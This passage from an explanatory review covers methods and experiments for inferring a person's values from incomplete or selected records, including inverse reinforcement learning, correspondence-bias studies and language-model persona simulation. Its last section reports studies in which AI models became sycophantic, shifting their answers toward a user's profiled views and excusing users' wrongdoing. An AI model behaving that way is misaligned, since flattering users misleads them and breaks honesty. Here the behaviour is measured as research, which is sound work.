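Here *x*ₙₜ is the recorded information about the patient at time *t*, *a*ₙₜ is the treatment given, and π* is the best policy, or rule for choosing treatments, under the inferred rewards. The method looks for the smallest *z* that keeps the mismatch between actual and best treatments below a tolerance, ζ. Setting every *z*ₙ to zero gives ordinary IRL. At the other extreme, *z*ₙ could list every treatment the patient received, which would fit the record perfectly without explaining any of the choices.

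"Smallest" needs a fixed scale, because a reward function could multiply a tiny *z* by a huge number. Benac and colleagues therefore restrict *z* to bonuses and penalties added to a reward function that all patients share. Each bonus or penalty applies to one action in one region of the recorded data, and the size of *z*ₙ is the sum of their absolute values. In the blood-pressure example, the shared rewards favour B by 1.1, so for a patient who received A, the bonus for A must exceed 1.1 to make A the better choice.

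The algorithm first sets every *z*ₙ to zero and fits the shared rewards to explain as much as the recorded data can. It then freezes those rewards and fits bonuses and penalties for each patient, lowering the score for each one it uses. If the shared rewards weren't frozen, the algorithm could improve the fit by changing them, and the size of *z* would no longer measure what the recorded data couldn't explain.

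Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated brain-tumour treatment, and real records of how intensive-care clinicians treated low blood pressure. In each test, they hid some information from the algorithm.

| Task and information available | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched after adding *z* | Average size of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
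| Navigation, two linked hidden choices | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded data | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
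| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden information mattered; elsewhere ordinary IRL was almost perfect. The improved matches alone are weak evidence, because the method fits *z* to the same actions it then has to match, using up to 120 numbers per stay in intensive care. The size of *z* is more informative. Modelling a traveller whose two turns depended on one hidden fact took about as much *z* as modelling a traveller with a single turn, while two independent facts took more than twice as much. In the cancer simulator, *z* grew as the researchers hid more. In intensive care, adding variables that hardly predicted treatment left *z* almost unchanged, so its size does not simply reflect the number of variables in the data set.

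A large *z* is a sign that context may be missing, but it does not recover that context. In the navigation tasks, the fitted numbers sorted the journeys into groups that matched the hidden facts but did not identify those facts. Applied to Lund, the method might separate essays from letters without showing that an editor was the reason. It also counts every real mistake as missing context, because it assumes that the decision-makers were nearly always right. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for specialists in intensive care, but much less so for someone arguing on a town forum.

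### Gaps in the middle of a record

Sometimes the decisions themselves are missing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) deleted a continuous stretch from each of 1,832 taxi trips on a network of 7,288 road links, then tried to recover what the drivers cared about, such as travel time and avoiding U-turns.

The simplest approach ignores the gap and learns from the stretches that remain. Expectation maximisation (EM) instead alternates between filling each gap with routes that the current reward estimate makes likely and refitting the rewards to the completed trips. A long gap has too many possible routes to list, so in practice the algorithm uses only some of them. Mai and colleagues avoid listing routes by solving a system of linear equations, one for each link. Each equation sets the chance of reaching a link equal to a sum over the links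 that lead into it, where each term is the chance of reaching the earlier link times the chance of turning from it onto the current one. The solution accounts for every possible route across the gap.

When each link had less than a 40% chance of deletion, the three approaches did about equally well. As that chance rose to 90%, the linear equations clearly outperformed the other two. EM with a limited search for routes did worse than ignoring the gaps, so reconstructing missing material poorly can be worse than not reconstructing it at all.

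The researchers chose the deleted stretches at random, which makes the problem much easier than the one Lund's sister created. If drivers had switched off their trackers before taking illegal shortcuts, the method would have filled the gaps with ordinary routes and underestimated how much the drivers valued speed. The method also needs a complete road map. A biographer who finds Lund in favour of the flood wall in March and against it in June has no comparable record of the ways he could have got from one opinion to the other.

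### Choices made to teach

People who know that someone is learning from them may choose differently, as a teacher does when picking examples of the bans Lund opposed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches a person walk to a goal and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The grass and the pavement are equally quick. If grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who just wants to get there, takes either route, while a *pedagogic* person takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

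Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to one in three if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that wrongly expects teaching therefore concludes far too much from an ordinary walk, while one that wrongly expects literal behaviour only learns less than it could.

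Milli and Dragan prove that in every task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than the opposite mistake. They assume that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, and that teaching never makes the result worse with a literal robot, meaning one that expects a literal person. A literal robot therefore does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person. With a literal person, it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because it is the best response to such a person.

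They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Some participants played only for their own score, while others knew that a learner would see their moves and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. As the proof predicts, wrongly assuming that someone was teaching gave worse results than wrongly assuming that they were playing only for score. The literal model, which assumes people play only for score, also did slightly better than the teaching model on participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently, since the teaching model described only 70% of these participants better than the literal model did. In simulations, this inconsistency explained only part of the shortfall.

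Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves more accurately did not help it infer what they wanted. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want, so an algorithm that correctly predicts Lund's next sentence has not necessarily identified her values. It is safer for a reader of her papers to assume that she just happened to write about an example, unless there is good evidence that she chose it to make a point.

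### Several reward functions in one record

A record may also mix choices that served different goals. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a method that Babes and colleagues published in 2011, which uses EM to sort sequences of choices into groups and fit a reward function to each. Suppose the current estimate has two reward functions, and Lund would put independence first 80% of the time under the first and 30% of the time under the second. A bundle of five items in which four put independence first is about 14 times as probable under the first function. If both were equally likely beforehand, the algorithm assigns 94% of the bundle to the first and 6% to the second. It then refits each function to its share of the bundles and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. The items must come in bundles with a common origin, such as a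 year's letters to one person, because separate statements, each either for or against independence, would fit one reward function as well as two.

The analyst has to tell this algorithm how many groups to look for. Choi and Kim removed that requirement in 2012 with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model in which each new bundle can join an existing group or start its own. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combined the same idea with neural networks, which can represent more complicated rewards. On three benchmarks its method outperformed established ones, and learning the number of groups worked better than fixing it in advance. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, the rewards component of the 2011 method has identified unknown reward functions, and researchers later used the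 approach to sort students into types by their behaviour. That application described each situation with just 17 discrete features, and most methods of this kind cannot handle large, continuous sets of states.

Such an algorithm would probably put Lund's essays in one group and her letters in another. One set of values and two audiences would produce the same groups, so the grouping would not show that she had two sets of values. Benac and colleagues draw the same contrast between methods with several reward functions, which explain variation by adding goals, and their own method, which explains it by adding context. A change of goals over time could also produce the groups if most of the essays are early and most of the letters late.

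### Values or mistakes?

All these methods assume that people pursue their goals at least fairly well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what we can infer from behaviour without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function, *R*, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits if *p*(*R*) equals the observed policy, π.

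For any reward function at all, some planner fits. Four explanations of why Lund refused the jobs abroad show how:

- She wanted to be near her parents and chose sensibly.
- She wanted to get away from her parents and always chose what she wanted least.
- She wanted nothing, and refused jobs abroad by reflex.
- She wanted only to do whatever she in fact did.

More observations cannot show which of the four explanations is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all four still fit that behavior. Anyone who acts on one of them cannot rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

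Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the explanations by reflex and perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that reproduces Lund's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce the explanation by reflex, so that explanation is close to the simplest possible. The explanation by perversity adds two minus signs to the sensible one, one on the rewards and one in the planner, which cancel out. The programs for these two explanations are therefore almost the same length, although they attribute opposite values to Lund.

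The weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. They point out that a full account of human biases would contain a great deal of detail, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating values from errors. A critic can reply that the shortest explanation of complicated behaviour may itself be complicated, and could be the sensible one. The razor would then favour it over the reversed version, which has extra minus signs, but the margin is tiny and depends on the programming language.

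A critic can also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and they too could invent absurd divisions that fit every observation. The comparison is less reassuring for values, because a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any division that predicts them correctly. Lund's relatives want to give her what she valued and spare her the results of her mistakes, so they need the right division even when all the candidates predict the same behaviour.

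Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much an algorithm could learn with fairly weak assumptions. They simulated agents with biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around small grids. One algorithm was given the agents' rewards on some tasks and learned from those tasks how the agents planned. Another was given no rewards but started from a planner trained to behave optimally. The researchers scored each algorithm by how much of the available reward someone would earn by acting on its conclusions.

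The two algorithms averaged 90% and 86%, compared with 80% for a fixed Boltzmann assumption and 67% for an assumption of perfect rationality. Without the optimal starting point, the second algorithm's score fell to 3%, much as one would expect from the theorem. The algorithms' flexibility also reduced accuracy when the agents really were rational. An exact model of planning then scored 98%, while the algorithm that learned from known rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that inference needs a middle way between learning biases and assuming them. Their agents were also easier subjects than people, who may have different biases in different areas of life.

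Intervening can sometimes reveal biases that observation alone cannot. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. A person who overlooks half of all successes behaves exactly like an attentive person in a world where success is half as common, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which is true. Confirmation bias, which leads people to discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect. If the observer makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up, while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. This test does not detect the person who overlooks successes, because they see a forced failure just as anyone else does. An assistant could in principle run such tests on a living user, but not on someone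 who has died and left only letters.

### From grids and clinics to texts

None of these studies inferred an author's values from what the author wrote. The evidence comes from simulated agents, people moving through grids, taxi drivers, students and clinicians. Biechy and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-4B, a small language model, makes the choices their theory predicts. Developers who train language models on human feedback routinely fit reward functions to people's choices between pieces of text, but those functions reflect the preferences of readers rather than the values of a writer.

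These methods would be harder to apply to texts. A clinician in the intensive-care data had four options each hour, whereas Lund could have written almost anything. Benac and colleagues warn that their bonuses and penalties become hard to fit when each state has many features, and a state that fully described a topic, an audience and everything said so far would have a great many. Texts also seldom show which alternatives the author considered. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work which found that a mistake about the available options can be catastrophic for IRL. If the magazine accepted only polemics, Lund's decision to send it a polemic instead of a tribute to her parents is no evidence of which she cared about more.

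## Experiments on how people judge a writer's views

Unlike an algorithm that knows nothing about a magazine's tastes, a human reader can allow for them. The historian could have learned that the magazine bought polemics against regulation and given Lund's essays less weight. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people make this kind of correction when they have the facts they need. The psychologists told readers that someone else had chosen which side a writer took on one subject, such as Fidel Castro or seat belts, then asked them to judge the writer's own opinion on it. The economists hid part of a set of numbers or outcomes and asked people to draw conclusions about the whole set. None of these experiments measured values in Schwartz's sense, and the economists' participants did not judge a person.

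### Essays on an assigned side

In the best-known test, described in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 psychology students at Duke University an exam answer of about 200 words on Cuba, supposedly by a student at the University of North Carolina, and asked them to estimate the writer's true attitude to Castro. The exam question, printed above the essay, asked for a defence of Castro's Cuba in some booklets, a criticism in others, and whichever the writer preferred in the rest. The researchers wrote the essays, aiming for the quality of a C+ answer with a few familiar arguments. Readers predicted how far the writer would agree with ten statements about Cuba, which gave a total between 10 (strongly against Castro) and 70 (strongly in favour).

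When the author had a free choice of side, the average estimate was 59.6 for the pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for the anti-Castro one. When the instructor had assigned the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Assignment cut the gap between the two averages from 42 points to 21. If readers had treated an assigned essay as no evidence of its author's views, the gap would have been close to zero.

The averages don't show how much readers disagreed about the assigned pro-Castro essay. Their estimates had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with three or four in each of the other groups. Jones and Harris suspected that some readers had taken the essay almost at face value while others had ignored it because of the instructions.

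They also worried that some students had overlooked the exam question or doubted the story, so they ran a second experiment with 97 students. The essay became the opening speech of a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold. The students understood that the debater told to defend Castro had felt little choice, rating it 2.08 on average on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Their estimates of the debaters' own views still hardly differed from those in the exam experiment, at 41.3 for the assigned pro-Castro speech and 23.7 for the assigned anti-Castro one. Some students first had to write a speech for an assigned side themselves, but this made no systematic difference.

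Other students read a speech that balanced arguments for and against Castro. A debater who gives a balanced speech when told to attack Castro is showing some reluctance, and readers did rate him as more favourable to Castro than a debater who gave the same speech when told to defend Castro. But they gave too little weight to the instructions, rating him at about 40, no higher than the debater who praised Castro when told to.

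A speech can also show that its author knows the arguments for one side, which may be a clue to what the author believes. In their third experiment, Jones and Harris weakened that clue by supplying the arguments. Students heard a recording in which a speaker from New Jersey or Georgia received a list of points for and against racial segregation, then argued for one side. The 121 students' estimates, on a scale from 15 to 105, followed the same pattern. In all three experiments, assigning the side removed only about half the gap between the estimates for the two sides.

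| Experiment | Gap with free choice | Gap with assigned side | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Castro, debate speech | 34.8 | 17.6 | 51% |
| Segregation, Northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 57% |
| Segregation, Southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 49% |

The segregation experiment comes closest to a study of values. A third of its questions were about subjects the speeches never mentioned, such as trade union rights and federal powers. The speech affected listeners' predictions on these subjects about as much as their predictions on segregation, so listeners inferred a general political outlook from one short speech arguing an assigned side.

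Psychologists call this tendency *correspondence bias*. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, define it as drawing conclusions about a person's lasting characteristics from behaviour that the situation can fully explain. They report dozens of careful replications and extensions of the essay experiment but no single accepted explanation, and they argue that several mistakes produce the bias. An observer may be unaware of the pressure on someone, underestimate how strongly such pressure affects most people, or see the behaviour as more extreme than it was. An observer may also notice the pressure but correct for it too little, and this mistake best fits the debate experiment.

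A later version of the experiment compared American and Japanese readers. Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, reports that Miyamoto and Kitayama found in 2002 that the Americans were more likely to show the bias and also thought the writer had been less constrained. Klein and colleagues included this study in Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated published experiments in many samples and settings. *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records the attempt as successful because participants again inferred the writer's attitude partly from the essay. That result supports the basic effect, which is separate from the difference between the two countries.

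### When an assigned essay is still evidence

Some of this inference may be reasonable. Jones and Harris point out that the instructor dictated the side but not the wording. A writer who believes in a cause may write about it with more conviction or better examples. Jones and Harris would have expected no gap if the writer had merely read out a prepared speech under strong pressure. The correct gap for an assigned essay is therefore not exactly zero, but nobody can calculate it from these experiments, because the essay writers were fictitious and had no real attitudes to compare with the estimates.

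Readers may also rely on what they already believe about people in general. Forsyth asked 221 students how many out of 100 students favoured seat belts and how many opposed them, then gave each an essay for or against them. Among students who learned that the writer's side had been assigned, those who read the essay in favour put the chance that the writer favoured seat belts at 66.5%. Their earlier estimate for students in general was 60.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who saw only the later figure might call it correspondence bias, although the readers had mostly assumed that the writer was like other students.

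The essay against seat belts had a much larger effect. Readers had estimated that about 26% of students opposed seat belts, but they put the chance that this writer did at 54%. The odds rose from about 0.35 to about 1.17, as if an opponent of seat belts were more than three times as likely as anyone else to write that essay when instructed to. If whoever assigned the sides ignored the writers' opinions, the side alone should not change the odds, so the whole increase would have to come from how the essay was written. But these readers also rated the writer's freedom at 3.3 out of 9, so many seem to have believed that the writer could have refused. That belief gave them a reason to raise their estimate, though perhaps not by so much.

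Jones and Harris gave readers of both assigned essays the same description of the author, so the readers' prior beliefs should have been about the same. The gap they found between 44.1 and 22.9 therefore came from the essays rather than from prior beliefs.

Another criticism is that the usual scale, which runs from disagreement to agreement, has no option for "I can't tell", the answer someone might want to give if they know only that the writer followed instructions. The midpoint means that the writer is neutral, which is a different claim. The psychologist David Funder added in 1987 that giving people an essay and asking for the author's attitude implies that they should use the essay. In a 1984 study by Miller and colleagues, about 70% of the readers of assigned essays called the information they had received unhelpful, yet their estimates still leaned towards the side of the essay.

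Kim and Park's Korean paper *기본적 귀인오류와 대응편향의 검증에서 태도귀인 패러다임의 방법론적 오류로 인한 문제점* (2018) reviews these criticisms and tests them on 98 American students. The students read essays for or against the view that talking face to face is better than email or telephone. In the assigned version, the writer was told to take one side regardless of his or her actual attitude. Before estimating that attitude, readers had to say whether they could judge it accurately. When the side was assigned, 44% said they could not, compared with 6% when the writer had a free choice.

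Among the 25 people who said they could not judge what the writer thought, the side the essay took made no detectable difference to their estimates, though the group was small. Readers of assigned essays overall still showed the usual gap between the two sides, with average estimates of 4.85 and 4.00 on a seven-point scale. Most of that gap must therefore come from the 56% who believed they could tell what the writer thought.

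Prior beliefs and forced answers explain part of the classic result. Even allowing for both, many readers who know that someone else chose the writer's side still think the text reveals the writer's opinion, and they are most likely to infer too much when that opinion is unusual. If an editor had ordered Lund to write an essay in praise of abolishing all building rules, a reader who knew about the order would probably still think her more radical after reading it than before.

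### Numbers that people did not see

Readers in the essay experiments had the whole text and only had to discount it as evidence of the writer's views. Someone working from a selected record must also consider the missing items. Evidence on how people do this comes mainly from experiments with numbers, where researchers can calculate exactly what a participant should have concluded.

In Enke (2020), *What You See Is All There Is*, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. In the Selected treatment, the computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if necessary to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and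 had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. Anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that each hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average.

Participants in the Control treatment saw the same numbers as those in Selected, plus a 70 in place of each hidden low number and a 130 in place of each hidden high one. Both groups had equal information, but the Control group did not have to think of the missing numbers. In one task the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110. Their average is 130, but counting two hidden numbers as 70 each lowers the correct estimate to 110. The average answer was 109.8 in Control and 119.4 in Selected.

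Across all eight tasks, the Selected group's estimates fell about halfway between the correct answer and the average of the visible numbers, on average. Few participants consistently answered halfway, though. Enke classified participants as using a stable method if at least three of their eight answers fitted the same degree of neglect. About 53% of people in the Selected treatment and two variants of it met this standard, and 87% of those either gave exactly the right weight to the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. The rest were inconsistent, but their answers also leaned towards the visible average. In one of the variants, participants first completed six practice tasks and learned the true average after each one, but they still neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else.

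People might make this mistake because the correction is too difficult or because they don't think about the hidden numbers. Enke's evidence mainly supports the second explanation. When he asked participants directly for the average of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% got it right. In another treatment, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random, so there was no selection to correct for and the best guess for each hidden number was 100. If the visible four averaged 120, the correct estimate was 110. Many participants still reported the average of the numbers they could see.

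Participants neglected the hidden numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even if the added difficulty involved only the visible numbers. Enke compared two sets of tasks in which a participant who had guessed "above" could be certain that every hidden number was a 70. The visible high numbers were all 130 in the simple version and values such as 104, 114 and 148 in the complex version. On a scale from 0 (the correct answer) to 1 (complete neglect), neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the simple version. Cutting the number of draws from six to two also reduced it by 0.2 to 0.3. Enke attributes this to people having less attention left for the hidden numbers when they are busy calculating with the visible ones.

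When the instructions and the screen included a hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown, median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Enke estimates that the hint removed about half of the bias. The hint contained no new information, since participants already knew the rule.

Warning people that evidence is missing seems to help little if they don't know the rule for what was hidden. López-Pérez and colleagues ran an urn experiment that hid most of the blue draws. The urn was equally likely to hold 10, 40 or 60 red balls, so about a third of the guesses should have been 60. Participants who knew the exact rule chose 60 in 31.3% of their guesses. Those who knew only that some draws were missing chose it in 53.1%, and those who had no warning chose it in 56.6%. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

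The people with the vague warning were also as confident as those who knew the rule. Average confidence rose over the ten rounds, even though by the end the visible draws were often so heavily red that an urn with at most 60 red balls in 100 was very unlikely to have produced them by chance. People who had taken statistics courses did no better. A reader of someone's edited letters is usually in the same position as the people with the vague warning, knowing that the editor left things out but not which things.

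The two studies had different results for people who knew the rule, since many of Enke's participants failed to correct for it. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that their task was easier, because participants only had to divide the number of red draws by a known total. This explanation fits Enke's finding about complexity, but neither study varied both the difficulty of the task and what people knew about the rule.

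Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied records that depend on other people's choices, as when someone thinking of starting a business can learn only from those who started one. A project in their game succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Each player saw one die and could then invest €1 to receive €3.40 if the project succeeded, which is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%. If the visible die shows 6, the chance is 15%. But players also saw the results of earlier projects, and only those in which other players, who had seen a different die, had invested. If the others invest whenever their own die shows 6 or more, 30% of the recorded projects with a 6 on the first player's die will have succeeded, so investing looks just worthwhile.

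The 192 players knew how the dice worked and could have ignored the record, but they relied on it heavily and invested too often. The problem grew worse when a computer that backed only successful projects replaced one of the three players in each group, because the record then looked even more favourable. The problem disappeared when all the players in a group saw the same die. In a second experiment, which removed the interaction between players, the great majority of people were still at least partly misled. By analogy, an editor who knows Lund's papers thoroughly and chooses the best evidence for a thesis may mislead trusting readers more than a careless editor would.

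### Good arithmetic on a poor sample

Much of this evidence fits the psychologist Klaus Fiedler's account of people as "naive intuitive statisticians", the subject of a 2006 book he edited with Peter Juslin. On this view, people handle the sample in front of them fairly competently, but go wrong by assuming that it resembles the whole without asking how it reached them. Enke reads his own results this way, and notes that Brenner, Koehler and Tversky applied the same idea to selection problems in their 1996 paper on one-sided evidence. Enke's participants could do the necessary calculation, and many averaged the visible numbers exactly. In the urn experiment, the more reflective people were more consistent in treating the visible draws as the full set.

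Some people generalize too much from a sample even after being told it is atypical. López-Pérez and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Hamill and others in which participants learned about a single welfare recipient. The case changed participants' views of how mature and hard-working recipients are in general, and the change was as large when the researchers had called the case highly atypical as when they had called it typical.

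The essay experiments also fit Fiedler's account less well than the experiments with numbers do. The readers knew that someone had assigned the side, confirmed it when asked, and on average corrected about half as much as they would have if they had ignored the essay. That average may combine two groups, one that takes the essay at face value and one that disregards it, like the split Enke found. Estimates for the assigned pro-Castro essay varied widely, and in Kim and Park's study some readers thought they could judge the writer while others did not. Both findings suggest two groups, but Jones and Harris did not classify individual readers, so this is uncertain. Whether there are two groups affects what would help someone reading Lund's essays. A reminder about the missing letters could correct a reader who has forgotten them, but it would do little for one who remembers what the magazine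 wanted and still believes that the essays show what she thought.

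## Experiments on language models given part of a person's record

A language model that answers in a person's name works from a prompt containing an interview, a survey history or a profile. It is seldom told how that material was selected, whereas Enke told his participants exactly how the computer chose the numbers they saw. Researchers have varied how much of a person's record goes into the prompt, what the record contains and how it is condensed, then examined how the model's answers change. Like the experiments on human readers, most of these studies measure attitudes, personality or choices rather than values in Schwartz's sense.

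### How much of a record a model needs

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer asked about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics, and ended by asking what they valued most. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how often people give the same answer twice.

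The researchers have since redone their analysis with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. They put one person's material in the prompt and asked the model to answer 150 GSS questions as that person would. They had already dropped 27 questions that the interview asked in almost the same words.

| Source of the predicted answers | Share matching the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
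| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model given age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Model given a random 20% of the interview | 67.1% |
| Model given a bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Model given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the full interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
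| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from the five demographic facts were hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. The full interview added nine points, and a random fifth of it added 6.7.

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 search the transcripts of 200 participants for answers to the 150 questions. Participants had stated 10.5% of the answers outright, and had stated or implied 41.4%. A single remark can bear on many questions. One participant's self-description as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations" gave the model a basis for guessing their view of the death penalty, and probably of much else. People tend to express an outlook like that in several answers, so a random cut usually leaves some trace of it.

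That robustness does not extend to selective loss. Suppose Lund had given an interview of 100 answers, ten of which showed how much her parents and her town mattered to her. If a computer deleted 80 answers at random, at least one of the ten would survive about 90% of the time. On average, two of the remaining 20 answers would be about her parents or the town, the same share as before. An editor who cut only those ten answers would keep 90% of the transcript but remove the subject completely. The computer's deletions, which leave data missing completely at random, would make a model's inferences somewhat less precise, but after the editor's cut, which leaves data missing not at random, a model would have to guess how much her parents and town mattered to her from 90 answers about other things.

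The evidence on content is less direct and comes mainly from comparing topics. In the interviews, participants had stated or implied the answers to about 70% of the GSS questions on facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes. The interviews outperformed the survey answers most on questions that many participants had answered outright while talking. The two were level overall, but the interviews worked better for background, work, religion and well-being, and the survey answers worked better for attitudes. The interviews also helped a little on questions whose answers a participant had neither stated nor clearly implied, where the model did about five points better than with demographics alone.

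Park and colleagues did remove material by subject in the personality test. When they used survey answers to predict a trait such as openness, they withheld every item about that trait, whichever way the person had answered. The predicted profiles still had a correlation of 0.82 with people's real ones, compared with 0.73 for demographics alone. An editor with a thesis, however, removes one side of a subject and keeps the other, which makes the omission less obvious. To test that kind of loss, a researcher could delete every answer in which a conservative participant departs from conservative opinion and measure how much the predictions change. Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, so outsiders cannot run this test on them, but some large collections of survey histories are public.

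For one row of the table, participants chose what to disclose by writing a paragraph of the kind they might use to introduce themselves to a stranger. In the published example, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions family, friends, sports and restaurants, but not politics or religion. The model did no better with these self-descriptions than with five demographic facts, and its answers matched a purely demographic prediction more often (75%) than they matched the person's (60%). The paragraphs were also far shorter than a fifth of an interview (about 1,300 words), so the comparison cannot separate the effects of selection and length.

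### Reversing what a profile contains

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the content, rather than the length, of the user profile given to an AI assistant. They measured how far the profile pushes the assistant's answers towards the user's own view, a tendency called *sycophancy*. In one test they reversed the user's preference, so that someone who had favoured option A now favoured option B. The assistant's answer moved to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases.

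The figure probably overstates how often a profile decides an answer, because the questions appear to come from a set of 1,000 that had already produced sycophantic answers, where the profile was known to matter. The test also concerned an assistant talking to a user, not a model speaking as the user. A model that answers as Lund is supposed to follow her preferences, while an assistant makes a mistake if it reverses its answer to a factual question because the user's taste has changed.

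The result still shows how much a model's advice can depend on who writes the profile. The historian and the neighbour's daughter would attribute opposite preferences to Lund. A model that followed the stated preference as closely as these assistants did would therefore give opposite advice about the flat and the room in her sister's house. Neither profile would contain anything to suggest that the preference it stated was wrong.

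People rarely state a preference so clearly in ordinary conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked two models to explain government policies on subjects such as abortion and taxes, with and without a student's conversations in the prompt. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own politics.

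Adding the conversations made no significant difference by itself. Ratings rose, by roughly a quarter to half a point, only when a model could work out the student's politics. One model guessed them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and the other for 45%. Both models declined to guess at politics far more often than at personality, probably because it is hard to infer how people vote from their requests for help with coursework, recipes and travel plans. What the students chose to discuss with a chatbot therefore limited what the models could mirror.

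### Summaries, profiles and retrieved passages

A long record is often condensed before it is given to a model, so a person or program must choose what to keep. Park and colleagues found that replacing each interview with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. The summaries removed the participants' own wording but kept the facts, so most of the interview's value for this purpose came from what people said rather than how they said it.

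Jain and colleagues found that condensing a record can change a model's behaviour much more than this. They took ten stories from an online forum where readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong, rewrote them as problems a student might have, and asked five models whether the student was at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it suggested no wrongdoing. The models received either no background, a participant's conversations, or a "memory profile" that a model had distilled from those conversations.

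| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with the conversations | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

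For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, although it cannot have contained more information. Jain and colleagues think this may be partly because the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the reply. Length may matter too, since conversations that had nothing to do with the participant raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A change in a model's answers after it receives someone's papers therefore does not prove that it has learned anything about that person.

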